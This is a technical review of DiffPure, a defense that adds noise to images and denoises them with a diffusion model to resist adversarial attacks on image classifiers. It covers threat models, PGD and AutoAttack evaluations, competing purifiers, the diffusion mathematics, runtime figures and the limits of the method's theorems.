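# DiffPure, a diffusion-model defense against adversarial images

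## Adversarial images, purification and diffusion models

DiffPure protects image classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. It adds random noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network better known for generating pictures), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at the machine learning conference ICML and reported that it outperformed the best defenses of the time, often by a large margin. The size of that margin depends heavily on how the system is attacked and how success is counted.

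### What the attacker may change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel an image by adding a hardly perceptible change, which they computed by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Networks still make such mistakes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with two nearly identical pictures of a panda that people cannot tell apart, only one of which the network labels correctly.

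Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition of a "small" change to an image in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Given an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker may submit any valid image $z$ with $d(x,z)\le\epsilon$, and wins if the classifier gives $z$ a different label. The distance $d$ and the limit $\epsilon$ together make up the threat model.

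Most of the evidence on DiffPure comes from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny images, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The standard CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet the limit is 4/255.

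The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the total change across the whole picture. Under the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, an attacker can move all 3,072 colour values by about 2.3 levels each, or a single value by half the range. The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows much more total change, since moving every value by the permitted 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74.

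### Counting successes

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly with the defense in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. A measured robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

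Random defenses such as DiffPure add a complication, since the same image can get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, saw this in their own random purifier. For many images the predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 runs, but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. They concluded that only the averaged prediction is a fair target. Other scoring rules are possible:

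- Worst-of-N robust accuracy counts an image as broken if the classifier mislabels it after any of N random purifications.
- Majority-vote robust accuracy uses the most common label over several purifications.

The choice can move the result a lot with no change to the defense or the attack.

### How the attacks work

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the details of the defense. If the defense is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draws. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals and must rely on the system's outputs or a substitute network. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using everything known about it.

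An attack that uses the classifier's weights is still not adaptive if it ignores the purifier that processes the image first. At $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Hill and colleagues' system had 78.9% robust accuracy against perturbations computed on the classifier alone, but 54.9% against an attack designed for the purifier.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic tool. It computes how the classifier's loss $L$ (its error on the true label $y$) changes with each colour value, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the image back inside the permitted limit if it has strayed, and repeats:

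$$x_{i+1}=\Pi\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_i,y)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the limit. Hill and colleagues found that PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of an unprotected classifier to zero, from a standard accuracy of 95.3%.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built as a minimum test for new defenses, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one searches at random without gradients. For defenses that use randomness, Croce and Hein used a variant that averages 20 gradients at every step.

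A single run of a randomized defense gives a noisy gradient, so the attacker averages gradients over several runs to find a direction that works overall. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Nie and colleagues expand EOT as "Expectation Over Time", but they cite Athalye and colleagues for it and mean the same thing.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack defenses whose gradient is unavailable or takes too much computation to calculate. The attacker runs the defense normally in the forward pass but replaces it with a simpler function in the backward pass. For a purifier, this function is usually the identity, because a purified image looks much like its input. The attacker therefore computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the original.

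All of these tools respond to gradient masking, where a defense appears robust because the attacker's gradients are uninformative. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses from a 2018 conference relied on it, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The causes they list include randomness and long chains of network evaluations, both of which purifiers tend to have. They also list warning signs, such as black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones, or a larger perturbation limit not helping the attacker. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that checking for these signs is not a conclusive test because they do not cover every case. They are specifically concerned with defenses that inject noise.

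### Adversarial training and its rival

The main competitor to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each training image, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify that perturbed image correctly. The inner problem can't be solved exactly, so adversarial training approximates the solution with a few steps of PGD.

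Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the defense lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The defense has held up unusually well. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network from this work over the whole test set, robust accuracy was still 44.0%.

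Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step requires an attack, and the defender has to choose the threat model in advance. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations has limited protection against other kinds.

Purification does not change the classifier. A separate generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, processes each input first and tries to return a clean version. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, note that such a model usually needs no class labels or information about the classifier. In principle, one purifier could be used with many existing classifiers and handle unforeseen attacks.

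### Purifiers before 2022

Early purifiers searched for a natural image close to the input. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short code into an image, and searched for the code whose image best matched the input. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, to search for a more probable image near the input.

Later work turned to energy-based models. These assign each image an energy $E(x)$ and treat low-energy images as probable, with density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. The purifier then runs Langevin sampling, a sequence of small downhill steps in energy with fresh noise at each one:

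$$x_t=x_{t-1}-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x_{t-1})+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

Running the chain for enough steps removes the perturbation but eventually erases the picture too, so the method depends on stopping in between. Hill and colleagues found almost no robustness with 100 steps or fewer and settled on about 1,500, which lowered standard accuracy from 95.3% to 84.1%.

Yoon and colleagues developed the earlier method most similar to DiffPure. They replaced the energy function with a network trained directly to remove noise, which cut the number of steps by orders of magnitude. They also added Gaussian noise to the input before purifying it. This noise masked the smaller adversarial perturbation and made the input resemble the noisy images used to train the network.

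These purifiers have done poorly under stronger attacks. The last row of the table includes a retest from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023). JEM-10 is an energy-based classifier that purifies its inputs with ten Langevin steps.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy, weaker test | Robust accuracy, stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46%, original evaluation | 9%, BPDA (Athalye and colleagues) |
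| JEM-10 | 47.6%, original evaluation | 9.9%, AutoAttack (Croce and Hein) |
| Hill and colleagues | 78.9%, PGD on the bare classifier | 54.9%, BPDA with EOT |
| Yoon and colleagues | 70.0%, BPDA with EOT | 33.5%, PGD with EOT (Lee and Kim) |

All rows are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 or 0.031, its rounded value. The image samples differ between rows, so the useful comparison is within each row.

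Nie and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier purifiers to their generative models. GANs tend to reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, energy-based models produce low-quality samples, and some purifiers lacked the right kind of randomness. This explanation is plausible, but the table suggests that measurement was also a problem. The 70.0% for Yoon and colleagues looks better than the 59.5% that Croce and Hein measured for the strongest adversarially trained network in their survey, but the first figure comes from BPDA with EOT and the second from AutoAttack. Researchers often used approximate gradients for purifiers because computing exact ones through a long purification loop needed too much memory. To avoid this problem, Nie and colleagues proposed the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation.

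### Diffusion models in continuous time

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image. The noise hides fine texture first, then edges, then overall shapes, until only static is left. Given a noisy image and how far along the process it is, the model estimates how to change each pixel to make the image slightly less noisy.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, gave this a continuous form. Time $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (static), and the image $x$ follows a stochastic differential equation, or SDE:

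$$dx=f(x,t)\,dt+g(t)\,dw$$

The first term is a predictable drift. The second adds fresh Gaussian noise at every instant, and $g(t)$ sets its strength. Here $w$ is a Wiener process, the continuous-time version of a random walk. This forward equation has no parameters to train.

DiffPure uses the variance-preserving version, or VP-SDE, which sets

$$f(x,t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x,\qquad g(t)=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$$

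The drift shrinks the image toward zero while the noise grows, and the two are balanced so that data starting with a variance of one keep it throughout. The noise rate $\beta(t)$ rises in a straight line, from 0.1 to 20 in Song and colleagues' experiments. Because the drift is linear in $x$, one can jump to any time without simulating the steps before it:

$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x(0)+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}$$

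Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. With those values of $\beta$, the original image has a weight of 0.28 at $t=0.5$, and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At $t=1$, the image's weight is below 0.01.

Running the film backwards takes one more ingredient. Let $p_t$ be the probability density of noisy images at time $t$. Its score, $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, is a list of numbers the size of the image that points toward more probable noisy images. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 gives the reverse process in terms of it:

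$$dx=\big[f(x,t)-g(t)^2\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big]dt+g(t)\,d\bar w$$

Time now runs from 1 down to 0, so $dt$ is negative and the signs flip. The drift undoes the earlier shrinking, and the score term pushes the image toward probable images. The last term, driven by a Wiener process $\bar w$ in reversed time, keeps adding new noise, so two reverse runs from the same noisy image end in slightly different pictures.

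No one knows the true score of natural images, so a neural network $s_\theta(x,t)$, the score network, has to estimate it. The training method is denoising score matching. Take a clean image $x$, pick a random time, add the right amount of noise to get $\tilde x$, and penalize the network for its distance from the score of that one noising step:

$$\min_\theta\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\|\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p_{0t}(\tilde x\mid x)-s_\theta(\tilde x,t)\big\|^2\Big]dt$$

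The weight $\lambda(t)$ balances the different noise levels. The network's target is the score of $p_{0t}(\tilde x\mid x)$, the Gaussian from the jump formula, and this score equals $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$. The network therefore learns to predict the noise added during training, up to a known factor. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the best possible prediction averages over them. Song and colleagues note that with enough data and a large enough network, this average equals the true score at almost every point.

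The training uses no adversarial examples and does not need class labels. To generate a new image, a numerical solver runs the reverse equation from pure noise at $t=1$ back to $t=0$, evaluating the score network at each step. DiffPure starts much closer to $t=0$, from a noisy copy of the image it has to clean.

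## How DiffPure purifies an image

DiffPure adds noise to an image, denoises it and then classifies it. Its main setting is the diffusion timestep $t^*$, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much noise DiffPure adds and therefore how long denoising takes.

### Adding the noise

Call the incoming image $x_a$. It may or may not carry an adversarial perturbation. DiffPure makes no attempt to find out and treats every image alike. Because the forward equation allows a jump to any time, one line of arithmetic produces the noisy image:

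$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*=0.1$. They do not print the end points of the noise rate $\beta(t)$, but their CIFAR-10 diffusion model is one that Song and colleagues trained, so the range of 0.1 to 20 should apply. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists the same range as the default for this equation. With it,

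$$\int_0^{0.1}(0.1+19.9\,s)\,ds=0.1095,\qquad \alpha(0.1)=e^{-0.1095}\approx 0.896$$

DiffPure multiplies the image by $\sqrt{0.896}\approx0.947$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.322. The diffusion model uses colour values from −1 to 1, so this noise equals about 41 levels on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale, and 0.059 after the multiplication.

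Suppose an attacker raises a red value from 200 to 208, which is a change from 0.569 to 0.631 on the model's scale. After the noising step, the clean value would be around 0.538 and the attacked value around 0.598, each with a spread of 0.32. Someone who saw the noisy value and knew the two possibilities would do barely better than chance at telling which one it came from, guessing right about 54% of the time.

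The noise hides the perturbation at any one pixel but does not remove it from the image as a whole. Suppose the attacker changed all 3,072 values by 8 levels, and an observer knew both the clean image and the exact perturbation. By combining all the values, the observer could tell almost without error whether the noisy image contained the perturbation, because the two cases lie about ten standard deviations apart. Whether the perturbation survives purification therefore depends on how the denoising treats a faint pattern that does not occur in natural images.

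### Removing the noise

There is no formula for jumping back from $t^*$ to 0, because the reverse equation contains the score network. A numerical solver has to go step by step. Putting the VP-SDE's terms into the reverse equation, and the score network in place of the true score, gives the drift and noise strength that DiffPure uses:

$$f_{\text{rev}}(x,t)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big],\qquad g_{\text{rev}}(t)=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$$

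The solver is the Euler–Maruyama method, the simplest one for stochastic equations. It treats the drift as constant over a short step of length $h$ and then adds a matching amount of random noise. Time runs backwards here, so the sign of the drift flips:

$$x(t-h)=x(t)+\tfrac{h\beta(t)}{2}\big[x(t)+2s_\theta(x(t),t)\big]+\sqrt{h\beta(t)}\,z$$

Here $z$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and $h=0.001$. At $t=0.1$ the noise rate is 2.09. The score is the network's estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, divided by −0.322, so the first update comes to

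$$x(0.099)\approx 1.001\,x(0.1)-0.0065\,\hat\epsilon+0.046\,z$$

The solver enlarges the image very slightly, subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, and adds fresh noise about seven times as large as what it subtracted. This still removes noise overall because the subtractions point in nearly the same direction from one step to the next and add up, while the fresh noise partly cancels itself out. The fresh noise also shrinks to about 0.011 (1.4 levels) in the last step. Over the whole run, it adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.33, roughly as much as the noising step added, and the score network has to remove both.

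Getting from diffusion time 0.1 to 0 takes 100 steps of 0.001, each with one call to the score network. Nie and colleagues also tried steps ten times shorter, but robust accuracy barely changed, so they kept 0.001 for all their experiments.

With a perfect score network, the output would be a random draw from the natural images that could have produced the noisy one. When the noise is moderate, most of those look much like the input, but the draw isn't guaranteed to keep the input's label. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *NADD*, which presents a later purifier built on a faster diffusion model. They use one-dimensional data in two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. A point from the upper cluster can pick up enough noise that the reverse run carries it to the lower one, which they call purification error. This can happen to clean images as well as attacked ones, which is why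 purification reduces standard accuracy somewhat.

In the last step, the classifier labels the purified image as it would any other image. DiffPure purifies once per prediction.

### Settings and the reasons for them

Nie and colleagues chose $t^*$ separately for each dataset and type of attack. The table lists these values with the resulting noise levels and numbers of network calls.

| Images and attack | $t^*$ | Weight of image | Standard deviation of noise | Network calls |
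|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, three kinds of attack with one setting | 0.125 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 125 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 150 |
| CelebA-HQ, $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.44 or 0.28 | 0.90 or 0.96 | 400 or 500 |

CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits, and the classifiers used on it detect whether a person is smiling or wearing glasses. The three attacks in the middle row are an $\ell_\infty$ attack, an $\ell_2$ attack with a limit of 1, and StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

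The noise levels for ImageNet and CelebA-HQ assume the same schedule as for CIFAR-10. The diffusion models for these two datasets use 1,000 separate steps instead of continuous time. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses an ImageNet model from the same source and reports a noise rate per step that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Multiplying by 1,000 steps gives the CIFAR-10 range of 0.1 to 20.

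DiffPure adds more noise to ImageNet images than to CIFAR-10 images, even though the ImageNet attacker is allowed only half as large a change, probably because ImageNet images are larger. In a larger photograph, many neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so the content survives more noise per pixel. The portraits are also large, and deciding whether someone wears glasses takes much less detail than choosing among a thousand classes.

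$t^*$ must be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation, but small enough to preserve what the classifier needs from the image. Nie and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to the threat model. This is true of the purifier's training, but choosing the best $t^*$ requires some idea of which attack to expect, as the first three rows of the table show. Their test of a single setting against three kinds of attack is closer to what a defender would face.

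The other choices mostly follow from wanting a purifier that works with existing parts. Nie and colleagues trained nothing. They downloaded three public diffusion models, which Nie and colleagues' code repository links to:

- for CIFAR-10, a continuous-time VP-SDE model from Song and colleagues' Score SDE library (the checkpoint `vp/cifar10_ddpmpp_deep_continuous`);
- for ImageNet, the unconditional 256 by 256 pixel model from OpenAI's Guided Diffusion library;
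- for CelebA-HQ, a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), the kind with separate steps that came before the continuous version.

DiffPure uses diffusion models because they produce varied, high-quality images, so the purified images should closely follow the distribution of clean ones. It uses the models as they are, so the purification does not depend on any particular attack or classifier.

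"Unconditional" means that the score network receives no class label. Some later purifiers use a classifier's prediction to steer the denoising toward a class. Nguyen and colleagues consider this highly risky because the prediction has to come from the image before purification. If an attacker has already misled the classifier, the denoising pushes the image further into the wrong class.

DiffPure also makes no use of the input $x_a$ after the noising step. Nie and colleagues tested a term that pulls the result back toward the input, but in a different sampler, a Langevin chain like those in the older purifiers. Of the six strengths they tried, the weakest worked best. This is only indirect evidence about DiffPure, whose noising step already discards some of the input.

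Finally, DiffPure adds random noise as it denoises. Every diffusion model of this kind has a deterministic counterpart, an ordinary differential equation that gives the same distribution of images at each time without adding noise. Nie and colleagues argue that randomness makes a defense harder to attack, and the deterministic version was much less robust in their tests.

### SDEdit and the other purifiers of 2022

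Before DiffPure, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) used the same procedure to edit pictures in *SDEdit*. A user paints a few coarse strokes, or pastes a piece of one photograph into another. SDEdit then adds noise and solves the reverse equation from there, which turns the edited picture into a realistic image with the same layout. Meng and colleagues pointed out that the reverse equation can start from any intermediate time, which earlier work on diffusion models had not explored. Nie and colleagues got the CelebA-HQ model from the SDEdit code library.

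In SDEdit, a larger starting time gives a convincing photograph that may ignore the user's drawing, while a smaller one keeps the drawing with all its flaws. Meng and colleagues found that starting times of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for reasonable drawings. That is much more noise than DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, since $t=0.3$ on the same schedule means a standard deviation of 0.78. More noise makes sense for SDEdit because a stroke painting is far from any real photograph, while an adversarial image is already very close to one.

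Setting the diffusion time is easier in SDEdit than in DiffPure. Meng and colleagues suggest that SDEdit users narrow down the best value by looking at the result and asking for more realism or more faithfulness. In DiffPure, the output goes to the classifier without anyone checking it, so the right value must be chosen in advance. Nie and colleagues added the use of the procedure as a defense, an analysis of $t^*$, and a way to attack the whole system through its denoising steps.

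Two other groups proposed diffusion purifiers within a few months. Wang and colleagues' method, GDMP, appeared in the same month as DiffPure, May 2022. It differs by guiding the denoising toward the attacked image. Their reasoning is that this image is close to the clean one in pixel values, so staying near it keeps the content intact. At each step they shift the mean of the model's usual update:

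$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu-s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}D(x_t,\,x_{a,t}),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance the diffusion model would use anyway, $x_{a,t}$ is the attacked image with noise added up to step $t$, and $D$ measures how different two images are. Near the end of the denoising, $x_{a,t}$ contains too little noise to hide the perturbation, so a strong pull toward it would put the perturbation back into the image. Wang and colleagues therefore make the strength of the pull, $s_t$, proportional to the ratio of noise to perturbation, which falls as the denoising proceeds.

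GDMP also purifies each image more than once. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used four rounds of 36 steps against an attack on the classifier alone, and two rounds of 50 steps against a stronger attack that took the purifier into account. A round of 36 steps adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.13, so each round damages the image less than DiffPure's single pass, and later rounds can remove what earlier ones left. They found that several short rounds worked better than one long round.

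The evidence for guidance is weaker. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, guidance raised GDMP's robust accuracy against PGD at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 only slightly, from 88.7% to 90.1%, and the attack did not account for the purifier. Lee and Kim later compared three types of guidance under an attack that computed gradients through a shortened version of the denoising, and GDMP was most robust without any guidance. For this reason, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which proposes adjusting the noise to each image, leaves GDMP's guidance out of its experiments. DiffPure's simpler design, without guidance, seems to have been the better choice.

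In July 2022, Blau, Kawar and colleagues described the purifier closest to DiffPure in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*. Like DiffPure, it adds noise to an image, denoises it randomly without guidance, and classifies the result, using a pretrained diffusion model and an ordinary classifier. They noted the method's similarity to SDEdit. They too argue that fresh noise at every step makes the defense harder to attack, even for someone who knows how it works.

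The main differences are in the settings. Blau and colleagues worked only with CIFAR-10 and started from step 140 of 1,000, a noise level of about 0.43. They moved back ten steps at a time, so one purification takes about 14 network calls, compared with DiffPure's 100.

### Running time and colour

Each network call takes time, and DiffPure makes a lot of them. Nie and colleagues timed single images on an NVIDIA V100, a data-center GPU from 2017:

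| Dataset and classifier | No purification | $t^*=0.05$ | $t^*=0.1$ | $t^*=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

At the settings used in the main experiments, purification makes classification about 190 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 276 times slower on ImageNet. Running the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images through the system one by one would take over 29 hours, compared with about 9 minutes for the classifier alone. An attack that includes the purifier has to run it at every step, which is so slow that Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images.

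The two rows are surprisingly similar, given that the ImageNet pictures have 64 times as many pixels. A single small image probably leaves most of the GPU idle, in which case processing images in batches would lower the average time per image. Wang and colleagues' timing is consistent with this. They evaluated the whole CIFAR-10 test set in about five hours on one consumer GPU, or 1.8 seconds per image, with 144 network calls for each image. Batching doesn't shorten the wait for a single result, however, and Nie and colleagues name running time as the first of two major limitations. They consider DiffPure unsuitable for real-time tasks and suggest using faster sampling methods.

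Such methods have since appeared. The cleanest comparison comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who timed several purifiers on ImageNet with the same H100 GPU. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds with 100 steps, and their own method, NADD, took 1.08 seconds with 29. NADD was just under four times as fast because it took fewer steps; the time per step was nearly the same. The 47-fold speedup reported in their abstract is relative to Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs eight rounds and took 47 seconds. The H100 alone made DiffPure 2.7 times as fast, since the same 100 steps took 11.13 seconds on the older V100.

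Larger time savings have required giving up some of DiffPure's simplicity. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, reduced the denoising to a single network call and report 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image. They used distillation, which trains a model to reach in one step the result that its slower teacher reaches in many. They included adversarial examples made against a classifier in the training, and they guide the purification with an outline of the edges in the input. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use a related approach, also training the purifier on attacks against a particular classifier, a ResNet-50, and report about 0.2 seconds. Both methods therefore lose some of the independence from attack and classifier that made purification attractive, though neither requires retraining the classifier.

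Times from different groups are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds for Lei and colleagues' method, eight times what Lei's group reported, and 53 seconds for DiffPure, three times what Nie and colleagues measured on ImageNet at their usual setting. Still, all of these measurements show that an image can now be purified in about a second or less, but they don't show how robust the faster purifiers are.

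The second limitation that Nie and colleagues name is that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that change an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. A likely reason is that the added noise barely changes an image's average colour. Suppose a corruption raises every red value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels. At any one pixel, the noise at $t^*=0.1$ hides the change. Averaged over all 1,024 pixels, the noise in the red channel shrinks to about 0.01, while the tint is still 0.059. The tint therefore survives the noising step almost as clearly as the picture's real colours do, and the denoising is unlikely to remove it because natural photographs can also have a reddish tint.

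## What the theory proves and does not prove

Nie and colleagues support DiffPure with two theorems. The first concerns the noising step and is a reason to make $t^*$ large. The second bounds how far purification can move an image, which is a reason to keep $t^*$ small. Neither theorem implies that the classifier will label a purified image correctly.

### Noise makes the two populations more alike

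Let $p$ be the distribution of clean images and $q$ the distribution of attacked ones. Running the forward equation to time $t$ turns them into $p_t$ and $q_t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to tell the two apart:

$$D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)=\int p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}\,dx$$

The KL divergence between $p_t$ and $q_t$, the distributions of clean and adversarial images at diffusion time $t$, is zero when the two are identical. Nie and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that this divergence keeps falling as $t$ increases until $p_t=q_t$.

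The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density moves and spreads under a stochastic equation:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot\Big(f\,p_t-\tfrac12 g^2\,p_t\,\nabla\log p_t\Big)$$

The same equation holds for $q_t$. Substitute both into the time derivative of the divergence and integrate by parts, which requires densities that are smooth and fall off quickly far from the data. The drift $f$ acts on both populations in the same way, so it cancels. What remains is

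$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)=-\tfrac12\,g(t)^2\int p_t(x)\,\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2dx$$

The integral is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two scores. It can't be negative, so the KL divergence can't increase.

*LoRID* (2024), a paper on a later purifier, contains a version of this result for diffusion models with discrete steps. The proof needs only the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence at one step equals the divergence at the next step plus a nonnegative term, which is the information about an image's origin that the new noise destroys.

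For three reasons, the theorem does not prove that the added noise will "wash out" adversarial perturbations. Nie and colleagues interpret it that way, and Nguyen and colleagues still did in 2026, writing that it implies the forward process eliminates the perturbations when the diffusion model is well trained.

The theorem holds for any two populations of images. If $p$ is photographs of cats and $q$ is photographs of dogs, the same proof shows that noise makes cats and dogs harder to tell apart. A defense needs the perturbation to fade while the label is still readable, but the theorem does not distinguish the perturbation from the features that determine the label.

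The theorem also doesn't account for which image belongs to which label. If an attacker swapped every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat, in a dataset with equal numbers of each, the clean and attacked populations would be identical and their divergence would be zero, but every label would be wrong. No attacker could do this within the usual limits, but the theorem doesn't include any limit. *LoRID* describes its own version of the theorem as capturing purification "at the distribution level", and the same qualification applies to DiffPure's.

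Finally, it gives no usable rate. The speed of the decline depends on the Fisher divergence, which nobody knows for natural images and their attacked versions. The earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with all 3,072 colour values moved by 8/255 gives an idea of the scale. The calculation behind it, which is not in Nie and colleagues' paper, starts from the length of the perturbation $\epsilon_a$ on the diffusion model's scale:

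$$\|\epsilon_a\|=\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{16}{255}\approx 3.48$$

After noising, the clean and attacked images are two Gaussian clouds of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\;\|\epsilon_a\|}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}$$

At $t^*=0.1$, the distance between the two clouds is 10.2. The KL divergence between them is half the square of this distance, or about 52. Averaging over many images cannot raise the divergence, so 52 is also an upper limit on the divergence in the theorem for perturbations of this size. The actual value may be far smaller, because the distributions are much harder to tell apart without knowing the clean image, but the proof doesn't show that it is small.

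More noise eventually hides the perturbation. The distance between the clean and attacked images is 2.8 standard deviations at $t=0.3$ and 1.0 at $t=0.5$, where the image itself has a weight of only 0.28. The noise reduces every difference between images by the same factor, so two photographs that differ by 0.5 per colour value stay eight times as far apart as the clean and attacked images at every noise level. Some noise levels would therefore hide the perturbation and still leave the two photographs distinguishable, but for a full-size perturbation they start near $t=0.5$. DiffPure uses $t=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, so if it removes such a perturbation, much of the removal must happen during denoising.

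Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested whether closeness between the populations of attacked and clean images explains robustness. They compared the two on CIFAR-10 using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are. Purification reduced this distance, but across different purifiers and diffusion times, a smaller distance did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy.

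### A limit on how far the image moves

Theorem 3.2 concerns the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x(0)$. It assumes that the score network's output never has a length above $\tfrac12 C_s$. Let $\gamma=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds$, which grows with $t^*$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x(0)-x\|\le\|\epsilon_a\|+C_\delta\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}+\gamma C_s$$

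For an image with $d$ colour values, and with $L=\log(1/\delta)$, the constant in the middle term is

$$C_\delta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{dL}+4L}$$ The three terms cover the perturbation, the random noise and the score network's contribution. The noise term combines two equal amounts, one from the noising step and one from the fresh noise in the reverse equation.

Nie and colleagues do not compute a value for the bound. For CIFAR-10, with $d=3072$, $t^*=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma$ is 0.0548 and $C_\delta$ is 80.9. The noise term is then $0.340\times80.9\approx27.5$, nearly eight times the length of the largest perturbation. Spread evenly over the image, it would change every colour value by 63 of the 255 levels.

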